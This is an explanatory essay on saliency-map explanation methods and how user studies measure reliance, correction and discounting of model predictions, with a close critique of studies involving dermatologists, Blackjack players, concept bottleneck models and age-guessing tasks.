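# Saliency maps as explanations for users: whether people correct a model less and whether they discount its predictions

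## Saliency maps and how their effect on users is measured

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that scores each part of an input by its influence on a machine-learning model's prediction. A map laid over a photograph usually colours the influential regions red and the rest blue. Developers use these maps to find faults in their models. Designers of decision aids also show them to the person who has to act on the prediction, such as a dermatologist examining a photograph of a mole. They hope that seeing which pixels drove the prediction will help that person judge better whether to accept or overrule it.

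Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. In a small study by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), doctors who saw maps made far fewer corrections to a model than doctors who did not. The maps may have helped the doctors understand the model, or the doctors may have stopped checking it. Telling these apart requires knowing what a map contains and what each measure of user behaviour captures.

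### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one score per class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on saliency maps, uses a network trained on 1.2 million photographs to distinguish 1000 classes, so it produces 1000 scores for each photograph. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 5 for "beagle", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "cat" become roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The class with the highest value is the prediction, and that value often appears on the screen as the model's confidence score.

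The user sees "beagle, 0.88" whether the network responded to the dog's ears or to the lawn under the dog. A saliency map adds one number per pixel, or per block of pixels, which gives the user some evidence about which one the network responded to.

### Three ways to compute a map

The plain gradient is the simplest method. If the score S of a class were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum. Close to any particular image I₀, though, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score:

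w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀

Mᵢⱼ = the largest |w| among the colour channels of pixel (i, j)

In the saliency map M, a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw score rather than the softmax output, since a softmax value can rise merely because the scores of other classes have fallen.

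A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is therefore zero and the plain gradient gives x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

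Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. (For pictures this is usually a black image.) The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the derivatives along the way and multiplies their average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

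The function f = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), is simple enough to work through by hand. The points on the line from baseline to input are (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on this line and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1. Multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 3, gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well. The two attributions sum to 6, the output at (2, 3) minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always sum to this difference, a property they call completeness.

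The plain gradient at the same point is (3, 2). It ranks x₁ above x₂ because one more unit of x₁ would add 3 to the output, while one more unit of x₂ would add only 2. This correctly describes small changes, but it does not divide the 6 between the two inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common shortcut, does not divide it either, since it assigns 6 to each input, or 12 in all.

On a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. In the example, 20 steps give 3.15 for each feature and 300 steps give 3.01.

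Completeness makes the attributions look more objective than they are, because they still depend on the baseline and the path. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the attributions for the same input become 2 and 3. If x₁ instead rises to 2 while x₂ is still 0, the output does not change, and x₂ is then attributed the whole 6. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that no other single path always treats two interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, accepts that this makes integrated gradients a natural choice but points out that every proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

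Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed for convolutional networks, stops short of the pixels. The layers of such a network produce grids of numbers, known as feature maps, and each grid responds to some pattern wherever in the image it occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are already complex (parts of objects, say) but still have a location. It computes a weight αₖ for each feature map Aᵏ and then adds the maps up:

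αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here y is the score of the class before softmax and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average effect that a feature map has on the score. If one feature map has the value 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 2 in its top right cell and a weight of −1, the weighted sum is 2 on the left and −2 on the right. ReLU then turns the −2 into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. But the step also hides evidence against the class, which users could use to decide whether to reject a prediction.

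Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the VGG network, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software then stretches the grid over the photograph, which gives the red areas their soft edges. The method separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, whereas an older technique produced nearly the same picture for both.

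A saliency method produces numbers, and researchers must choose how to draw them. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew saliency maps as plain masks, contour lines and heatmaps, and asked people whether the map fitted an object in the image. People's answers varied with the drawing style, and they accepted a map that was too large for the object more readily than one that was too small. Two experiments that use the same method on the same network may therefore show participants rather different images.

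### What a map leaves out

All three methods show which parts of an image influenced the prediction, but not what the network detected there. Müller counts this among the basic limits of saliency maps. In bird recognition, for example, heatmaps for different species usually highlight the head or upper body, so they look almost identical, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). The user can only guess whether the colour, the texture or the shape of the beak determined the prediction.

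Not knowing what a model detected in the highlighted region matters most when the prediction is wrong. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which combines saliency maps with named concepts, describes an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the score for that class. A heatmap with a red patch on the ox's flank would have been accurate, but it would have looked much the same for a correct prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes more generally that people who know only which part of an image a model used have to guess which features it detected there, and may guess wrong.

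A map also does not show how the network combined its evidence. The product x₁·x₂ had an output of 6 and attributions of 3 and 3. With the same baseline and input, the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same output and attributions. But if x₁ drops to zero, the product falls to 0 and the sum only to 3. A user therefore cannot tell from the map whether the prediction would hold without one piece of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that a network uses.

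All this assumes that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Researchers test faithfulness separately, and a map that passes these tests can still be of little use to the person looking at it.

### Measuring what users do

A typical experiment gives every participant the same cases and predictions but shows maps to only some participants, with the rest serving as the baseline. In a one-step design, people see the case and the prediction together and then answer. In a two-step design, they answer first, then see the prediction and may revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Twenty used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, including some that used both. Several measures need the answer people give before they see the prediction,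 which only a two-step design records.

The intervention rate is the number of changes that users make to a model's output or intermediate values, divided by the number of cases. The only way to intervene on a yes-or-no prediction is to override it, but other systems allow more. Furby and colleagues used concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features such as "plaque" and then compute the answer from them, and gave users a slider between 0 and 1 for each feature. A user may move a slider to repair a mistake (error correction) or just to see what happens (probing). Furby and colleagues counted a move as error correction if the user changed that feature only once for the case and left the value within 0.1 of either end, and as probing otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it misclassifies some corrections. For example, if a doctor corrects a feature to 0.8 because she is only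 fairly sure, the change counts as probing.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's. Furby and colleagues use it as a proxy for trust, as is common, but people can agree with a model without being influenced by it. If a user and a model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the user never sees the model's answers. Two-step designs avoid this problem by measuring the switch fraction, which is how often users switch to the model's answer when their first answer differed from it.

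For numerical predictions, such as a price or an age, the simplest measure is the distance |m − u| between the model's prediction m and the user's final answer u. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used it in experiments on New York apartment prices and then added another measure, because distance confuses being persuaded with having agreed all along. That measure is the weight of advice:

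weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the answer before seeing the prediction and u₂ the answer after. Say the model's prediction is 40. One user starts at 30 and ends at 34. She has moved 4 of a possible 10, a weight of 0.4, and finishes at a distance of 6. Another starts at 39 and stays there. His weight is 0, since the prediction did nothing to him, but he finishes at a distance of 1. By distance he looks like the more devoted follower of the model.

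Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the prediction, and it can become very large when the two are close. A user who goes from 39 to 42 in the same example scores 3. The formula also ignores direction because it uses absolute values, so moving from 30 down to 26, away from the prediction, again scores 0.4. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, therefore keep the sign and cap the value at 5 in either direction, whereas most researchers cap it at 1.

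They also found that an average weight can be misleading. People seemed to decide first whether to use the advice and then how far to move toward it, and only 34% to 54.5% of responses changed, depending on the task. An average weight of 0.4 can mean that everybody moves two fifths of the way, or that two fifths of people adopt the prediction outright and the rest ignore it. A map might well affect whether people use the advice without affecting how far they move, or the reverse.

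Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. When the researchers asked for an estimate before introducing the model, people who could see its workings corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed what was odd about an apartment before the model's details overwhelmed them. If so, the two-step design itself helps users slightly, and its results may not carry over to a clinic where the prediction is on the screen from the start.

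Self-reported influence is what people say about their own use of the model. Furby and colleagues had participants state for every case whether the model's suggestion, its features, or neither had influenced them. Such answers are easy to collect, but they can differ from behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in a simple, visible model than in a complex, hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, yet their price estimates followed the two models equally closely. I would therefore not treat a statement that one gave a model little weight as interchangeable with a low weight of advice.

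### Relying too much, too little, and in the wrong places

Overreliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, and discounting means giving a prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. Identifying discounting therefore requires some idea of the right weight. If the user's and the model's errors are independent and neither is systematically high or low, the best weight on the model is σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σₘ²), where σᵤ and σₘ are the standard deviations of their errors. If the model's errors are half as large as the user's, the best weight is 0.8, and the user who moved from 30 to 34 discounted the prediction heavily. The same person can discount a model in most cases and overrely on it in the few where it fails.

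Published rates of overreliance are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. Suppose a user initially disagrees with the model on 20 yes-or-no cases, the model is wrong in 5 of them, and the user switches to the model's answer in 3 of those 5. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides by the 5 cases in which the model was wrong, which gives 60%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all 20 initial disagreements, which gives 15%. Many studies don't consider first answers, so they count users as overreliant even when a wrong prediction only confirmed the wrong answer they already had.

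Team accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, is what a hospital would care about, but it does not show how a team achieved it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same gain can come from adopting good advice more often or from telling good advice from bad. To distinguish the two, a study needs to report overrides separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

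The number of corrections is a poor guide. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and 20 are wrong. Overriding a prediction flips the answer, which corrects a wrong prediction but makes a right one wrong.

| Invented example | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong predictions (out of 20) | 16 | 8 |
| Overrides of right predictions (out of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| All overrides | 24 | 10 |
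| Agreement with the model | 76% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 4 | 12 |
| Final errors | 4 + 8 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 |
| Team accuracy | 88% | 86% |

With maps, users make 10 corrections instead of 24, and a larger share of them fix a real mistake (8 of 10, against 16 of 24). But the team makes two more errors, because overreliance, the share of wrong predictions that users leave uncorrected, triples from 20% to 60%. Someone who looked only at the corrections could miss this and conclude that the maps had taught people when to step in. If users with maps had instead corrected 14 of the wrong predictions and spoiled 2 right ones, they would also have made fewer corrections than before (16 instead of 24), but only 8 errors would have remained.

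*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes to separate how often people follow a model from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad, and a rough version of that idea works on these numbers. With maps, people made ten overrides, which could correct at most 10 of the model's 20 mistakes. At least 10 of the 14 errors that remained were therefore due to how rarely people intervened, and the other 4 came from overriding the wrong predictions. Without maps, people intervened often enough to get down to 4 errors, but they ended up with 12 because they overrode some of the wrong predictions.

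Mishra and colleagues observed something similar with real people, although they did not use saliency maps. In their experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with the help of a model that drew on photographs and written specifications. Some participants also saw what each source suggested alone. When the two sources agreed, people who could see this followed the model more, whether or not it was right. Agreement did not indicate whether the model was right, because the researchers had chosen cases so that it was right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or conflicted.

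## Doctors and Blackjack players who could correct the model

The doctors in Furby and colleagues' study could edit the named features that their model used to compute its answer. Most image classifiers have no such features, so a user who thinks the model has misclassified a photograph can usually only overrule it, though some systems let users steer the model's attention to another part of the image.

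### How a concept bottleneck model works

The name comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Such a model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, takes the pixels x and predicts a value for each named feature, called a concept. The second part, f, computes the answer from those values alone. One model built by Koh and colleagues grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Those ten values form the bottleneck, because f receives no other information about the X-ray. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur value, and f recomputes the grade.

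An invented model for skin lesions shows what an edit can do. It has three features and adds them up with fixed weights:

z = 3 × ulcer − 2 × scale − 1 × plaque

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For one photograph, g predicts 0.7 for ulcer, 0.1 for scale and 0.8 for plaque. This makes z 1.1 and the probability 0.75, so the screen shows "malignant". A doctor who sees no ulcer drags that slider to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.27 and changes the label to "benign". Another doctor thinks there is an ulcer but no plaque, and drags the plaque slider to 0. This may be just as good a correction, but the probability rises to 0.87 and the label stays "malignant". Neither doctor could have known beforehand whether the label would change, which is a good reason to move sliders even when nothing looks wrong.

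Koh and colleagues tested such edits without users. They simulated an expert who never errs by replacing predicted features with the true values from the dataset. On the knee X-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two features cut the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one version of the model, trained to favour accurate grades over accurate features, putting in the true features made the grades slightly worse. They wrote that it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist and the model together do better than either alone.

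Real users are often unsure about a feature. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) therefore treated an edit as a probability, so a doctor who thinks a lesion is probably there might enter 0.7. Models trained only on definite labels benefited far less from uncertain edits than from certain ones. Furby and colleagues would count an edit to 0.7 as probing, so some of the edits they classed that way may be sincere corrections by doctors who were unsure.

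Saliency maps and sliders explain different parts of the model. A map for the feature "ulcer" marks the pixels that raised the value for "ulcer", so it explains g and may help a doctor decide whether the model has detected a real ulcer. The map doesn't show how f uses that value, so the doctor has to move the slider or work out from many cases how much an ulcer matters for the diagnosis.

### Twelve doctors and ten photographs

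Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees. Each had to distinguish malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The model predicted 22 features of the lesion and used them to predict whether it was malignant. It was right on 88% of its test photographs but only 70% of the ten in the study. All the doctors saw the prediction, the feature values and a slider for each feature, and six of them also saw saliency maps.

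Neither the preprint nor the conference version of Furby and colleagues' paper names the method behind the maps. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), used the same types of network and may indicate the method. For playing cards, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. For chest X-rays, they used a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM. The maps usually marked the right playing card but were much less reliable at marking the region that radiologists had outlined on an X-ray. If the skin maps resembled the X-ray maps, some of the doctors saw red patches in odd places.

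The difference in behaviour was large. The doctors without maps made 82 interventions, and those with maps made 11.

| Group | Interventions | Error corrections | Probing | Images or moves touched | Interventions that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, no maps | 82 | 48 | 34 | 27 | 12 |
| Doctors, maps | 11 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Blackjack, accurate model, no maps | 55 | 11 | 44 | 14 | 8 |
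| Blackjack, accurate model, maps | 29 | 0 | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Blackjack, inaccurate model, no maps | 73 | 47 | 26 | 21 | 8 |
| Blackjack, inaccurate model, maps | 86 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 8 |

Doctors without maps made 82 interventions. Furby and colleagues report that they averaged 3.04 for each image on which they intervened, so they intervened on 27 images. Doctors with maps made 11 interventions and averaged 2.20, so they intervened on 5 images. Each group saw 60 images (six doctors with ten each), so the doctors without maps moved a slider on 45% of them and the doctors with maps on 8%.

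Doctors with saliency maps also moved the sliders differently from those without. Without maps, a doctor who intervened on an image changed 2.8 features on average and left them about half the slider's length from where they had started. With maps, a doctor changed a single feature and left it 0.11 from its original value, although the average move was 0.39. These doctors seem to have moved a slider to see what would happen and then moved it back. Furby and colleagues write that almost all the interventions in this group ended in a reversal, but their table lists reversals in only 5 of 11.

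The doctors with maps made fewer corrections but diagnosed more images correctly, 81.7% (49 of 60) compared with 75% (45 of 60) for those without. Three of the four extra correct answers were melanomas, which matter most in a clinic. But if maps had no effect, a lead at least this large would still occur in about 9% of such experiments (p = 0.09). This figure comes from a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that maps do harm, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it.

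### Blackjack with a good and a bad adviser

In the second study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack, a card game in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each turn, the model suggested a move, such as taking another card or standing, based on features such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. Everyone played one game without the model and then 14 with it.

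Furby and colleagues built two models. The accurate one suggested the best move, according to a standard strategy guide, 98.9% of the time. They trained the inaccurate one on cards whose aces and sevens had an unusual design, then ran it on an ordinary deck, where its accuracy dropped to 81.3%. They assigned four groups of 13 players to each model. One group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the features, a third had sliders as well, and the last had sliders and maps.

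With the accurate model, players who saw maps intervened less (29 times instead of 55), as the doctors had. With the inaccurate model, they intervened more (86 times instead of 73), which does not fit a simple claim that maps make people intervene less. They made about half as many error corrections (25 instead of 47) but more than twice as many probing moves (61 instead of 26). Across all three comparisons, including the doctors, error corrections were lower with maps, while probing was higher only with the inaccurate Blackjack model and lower in the other two.

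Maps did not consistently improve or worsen play. Furby and colleagues report accuracy separately for players who used the sliders and players who did not. With the inaccurate model, players who saw maps chose the best move 86.6% and 83.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 84.3% and 75.7% for players who did not see them. With the accurate model, both figures were 83.4% with maps, compared with 83.8% and 86.6% without. The standard errors range from 2 to 6 percentage points, so most of these differences could be noise. The most accurate group, at 91.0%, had the accurate model and could see its features but had neither sliders nor maps.

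### Did the maps give the doctors insight?

Furby and colleagues conclude from the drop in interventions that the maps "provide sufficient insight into the model's behaviour". On this reading, doctors without maps had to move sliders to find out how the model worked, which doctors with maps didn't need to do.

Some of the study's evidence fits this explanation. The few interventions by doctors with maps look exploratory. They also became much less frequent during the study, whereas doctors without maps started moving sliders again on later images, though this decline is based on only five images. In the closing survey, doctors with maps agreed more strongly that they had understood the explanations (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), but less strongly that the explanations had helped them understand causality (2.8 against 3.2). The two groups' overall scores were almost identical.

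The larger problem is that insight into the model should have reduced probing but not error correction, since the model's mistakes were still there to correct. If anything, a map that shows where the model found a "plaque" should make a false plaque easier to spot. Both groups worked with the same model and the same ten photographs, so they faced the same mistakes. The model got 91.2% of features right on its test photographs. At that rate, it would make about two mistakes among the 22 features of each image, or nearly 120 in the 60 images that each group saw. The true number may be higher, because the model did poorly on the study photographs. Doctors without maps made 48 error corrections, while doctors with maps made none, and only three of the latter group's interventions moved a feature across the midpoint between "absent" and "present".

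The Blackjack results support the same conclusion. Players with the inaccurate model had the most to find out, and among them the maps were associated with more probing and less correcting. If the maps had given them insight, these players would have probed less and corrected more.

Perhaps the doctors with maps noticed the mistakes but saw no point in correcting them. They entered their diagnosis separately, so they could leave "plaque" at 0.9, disregard it and still answer correctly. Corrections also rarely changed the model's answer; only 12 of the 82 interventions in the group without maps did so. Furby and colleagues found that the features became more accurate or stayed level after the doctors' edits, but the diagnoses that the model computed from them did not improve as they had with the never-erring expert of Koh and colleagues. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relies on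 different features than doctors do. A doctor who realized this might stop adjusting the sliders, but the doctors without maps had more opportunity to realize it because they moved the sliders far more often.

A less flattering explanation is that the maps reassured the doctors. A doctor who sees a red patch on the lesion next to the word "plaque" may take it as proof that the model examined the right spot, and move on. This would explain why error corrections in particular fell. But if it were true, doctors with maps should also have accepted more of the model's wrong diagnoses, and there is no sign that they did. Doctors with maps agreed with the model's first answer on 47 of 60 images, and doctors without maps agreed on 46. On the images where nobody touched a slider, agreement was 81.8% in both groups.

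Furby and colleagues do not report how often the doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis, but a rough estimate is possible. The model was wrong on three of the ten photographs, so each group saw 18 wrong predictions. If every answer was one of the two diseases, then

wrong predictions accepted = (agreements − correct diagnoses + 18) / 2

This gives (47 − 49 + 18) / 2 = 8 for the doctors with maps and (46 − 45 + 18) / 2 = 9.5 for those without. The count should be a whole number, so the published figures must contain some irregularity and these results are approximate. They suggest that both groups accepted around half of the wrong predictions, which is a lot of overreliance for specialists. They also suggest that the maps did not obviously make it worse, so if the maps reassured anyone, it was about the features rather than the diagnosis.

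Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out. Seven of the 12 doctors ever moved a slider, and the subgroup averages that Furby and colleagues report imply that four of the seven had no maps and three had maps. The groups therefore hardly differed in how many doctors tried the sliders. They differed in how often those doctors intervened, and two doctors account for almost 60 of the 93 interventions. At least one of the two must have been in the group without maps, since the group with maps made only 11 interventions, and probably both were. Suppose these two would have moved the sliders often whatever the screen showed. Splitting the 12 doctors at random into two groups of six would put both of them in the group without maps 23% of the time (6/12 × 5/11).

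On its own, the gap between 82 and 11 is therefore weak evidence about maps. The fall in error corrections among Blackjack players adds some support, since it appeared with both models. But only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, so a few very active players may have strongly affected those totals too.

### How much weight the doctors gave the predictions

Furby and colleagues also write that participants reported placing "little weight on the model's predictions" and infer that the doctors preferred their own intuition. The doctors had stated what influenced them for every image, but neither version of the paper reports how often they gave each answer. The quoted remark comes right after a sentence about saliency maps, but it is unclear whether it refers to all 12 doctors or only to those who saw maps. The remark therefore cannot support the claim that maps make people discount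 a model.

Furby and colleagues report little difference in behaviour, however. Doctors agreed with the model 80% of the time with maps and 81.7% without, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59). These figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count a doctor as agreeing if her diagnosis matched any answer the model gave, before or after she moved a slider. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor whose edit flipped the model's answer counted as agreeing whatever she decided. Agreement with the model's first answer, which avoids this problem, was 78% with maps and 77% without.

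The doctors agreed with the model about 15 percentage points more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent of the model's. With independent mistakes, doctors who are right on 75% of images would agree 60% of the time with a model that is right on 70% (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). For doctors who are right on 81.7%, the figure is 63%. Either the predictions influenced the doctors more than they said, or the same photographs misled both the doctors and the model, which is common with difficult images. The study cannot separate these possibilities because the doctors gave no diagnosis before they saw the model's. For the same reason, switch fraction and weight of advice cannot be calculated.

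Even if the doctors gave the predictions little weight, they did not necessarily discount them. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs, so a dermatologist who does better than that unaided has good reason to follow her own judgement. None of these doctors worked without the model, so we don't know how well they would have done unaided.

Elsewhere, Furby and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that doctors who leave the sliders alone trust the model too much and that interventions help to calibrate trust. Where doctors did not intervene, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Where they did intervene, they had agreed with its first answer only 65.6% of the time (p = 0.03 for the difference). But doctors may well have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. It is also hard to reconcile the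 claim that doctors trust the model too much with the claim that they give it little weight.

### Larger trials without maps

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (September 2026) criticised the study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* and ran two much bigger ones. They object that 13 Blackjack players per group are too few and that Blackjack is not a typical use of such models. They also point out that a slider between 0 and 1 makes little sense for a feature that is either present or absent. A player who leaves it at 0.6 may mean almost anything, which makes it harder to tell whether the player was correcting an error or probing the model. Their main complaint about the doctors' study is that it had no group without the model, no group that saw only the diagnosis and no group that saw features without sliders, so one cannot tell whether the model, its features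 or the sliders helped anybody.

The complaint is fair, although Bogani and colleagues slightly overstate it when they write that the Blackjack study had no condition without support. Each player's first game had no support, and players chose the best move 74.4% of the time in it. But because that game always came first, any later improvement may be due to practice. The missing groups don't affect the comparison between doctors with and without maps, where only the maps differed, but that comparison is weak because it was small.

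The two trials by Bogani and colleagues show how people behave when they can correct a model, but they used no saliency maps, so they cannot establish what maps do. In one trial, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each model had six features, which participants could switch on or off with a click. Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received no feedback on their answers.

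| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In the email trial, any help from the model improved people's accuracy, but showing features along with the model's answer gave no significant further improvement. In the bird trial, only the two groups that saw features did significantly better than people working alone. Being able to change the features made almost no difference to average accuracy in either trial.

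One reason is that many people who could change features never did, 36% in the email trial and 35% in the bird trial. Participants also varied widely. The average in the bird trial was 9.6 interventions over the ten photographs, with a standard deviation of 11.0. With that much variation, two groups of six people under identical conditions would typically differ by about six interventions per person (11.0 × √(2/6) = 6.4). The two groups of doctors in Furby and colleagues' study differed by almost 12 (13.7 without maps, 1.8 with). The comparison is loose because the doctors had 22 sliders instead of six switches, but it makes chance a somewhat less plausible explanation for their gap, without ruling it out.

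The people who did intervene were more likely to change features that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the bird trial they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. For emails the rates were 22% and 9%. Bird features such as a striped chest are easy to check, whereas people may reasonably disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the study items themselves, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% for emails. Even with birds, users left two thirds of the wrong features unchanged, so the doctors who saw maps and corrected nothing were an extreme case of a common tendency to leave errors in place.

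Participants classified 88% of bird photographs correctly when they changed at least one feature and 79% when they changed none. For emails, accuracy was about the same either way (82% and 83%). When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a feature, accuracy in the bird group that could change features rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. The rise was largest for photographs the model had got wrong, from 60% to 65%.

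These comparisons don't establish that correcting a model helps people catch its mistakes, or that anything which discourages corrections, perhaps including maps, does harm. The participants decided for themselves whether to intervene, and those who did may have been more motivated and would then have done better even without the switches. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that leaving out the same kind of people in the email trial brought no comparable gain, so motivation is unlikely to explain everything. Their reply is only partly convincing, because careful inspection helps more when there is a clear feature to find, such as a striped chest, than when the features are vague. Their statistical model accounts for some people being better overall and some photographs being easier, but it cannot account for a person choosing to intervene on the photographs where she can see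 the bird clearly. Removing that doubt would require an experiment that randomly determines when people may intervene.

Bogani and colleagues also checked whether wrong features made participants reject the model's answer when it had classified a bird photograph correctly. For people who could see the features but not change them, each additional wrong feature lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 28%. This decline was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the pattern among people who could change the features (p = 0.042), for whom wrong features had almost no effect. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong features. If the effect is real, a visible mistake in an explanation can lead people to discount a correct prediction, and letting them fix the mistake may prevent that.

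## Guessing ages with a model's prediction and a map

In Bogani and colleagues' bird trial, people who could see a wrong feature but not fix it may have become more likely to reject a correct answer. A saliency map can also look wrong, for example when a model is judging a person's age and the map marks the wall behind them instead of their face. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether such maps make people discount a prediction. They recruited 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each guess ages from ten photographs. The best guessers earned double pay.

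People and models both guess ages fairly well but often disagree, so a model's prediction can influence a person's guess. Because that guess is a number, a map can shift it slightly without reversing it.

### One model and three kinds of map

The predictions came from a neural network that missed the true age by an average of 5.24 years on its ordinary test photographs. Its average error in the trial was 8.5 years, because Chu and colleagues drew photographs evenly from all ages and the errors are often much larger for older people. They also chose the photographs so that the model had been more accurate than earlier human guessers on half of them and less accurate on the other half.

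Chu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups. Some guessed unaided, some saw only the model's prediction (the baseline without maps), and three groups saw the prediction with a map. The researchers computed the faithful map by applying integrated gradients to the network that made the prediction. It mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose.

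The spurious map came from a second network trained on doctored photographs. Their pixel values outside the face had been multiplied by a factor that rose with age, from 0.25 at birth to 5 at age 100, so the network could estimate age largely from the background. Its maps often marked the background as well as the face. A program made the random map without a network, by scattering a cloud of spots near the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed.

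All three groups saw predictions from the first network, so any difference between the groups must come from the maps or from chance. They were also given a short guide to reading the maps, asked to consider them, and told how accurate the model was.

Even the faithful map did not show whether a part of the face raised or lowered the model's estimate. Integrated gradients produces positive and negative values, but Chu and colleagues showed only their absolute size. A wrinkle that raised the estimate and a smooth cheek that lowered it could therefore look equally red. A user who suspected that the model was wrong about the cheek could not tell from the map whether to guess higher or lower.

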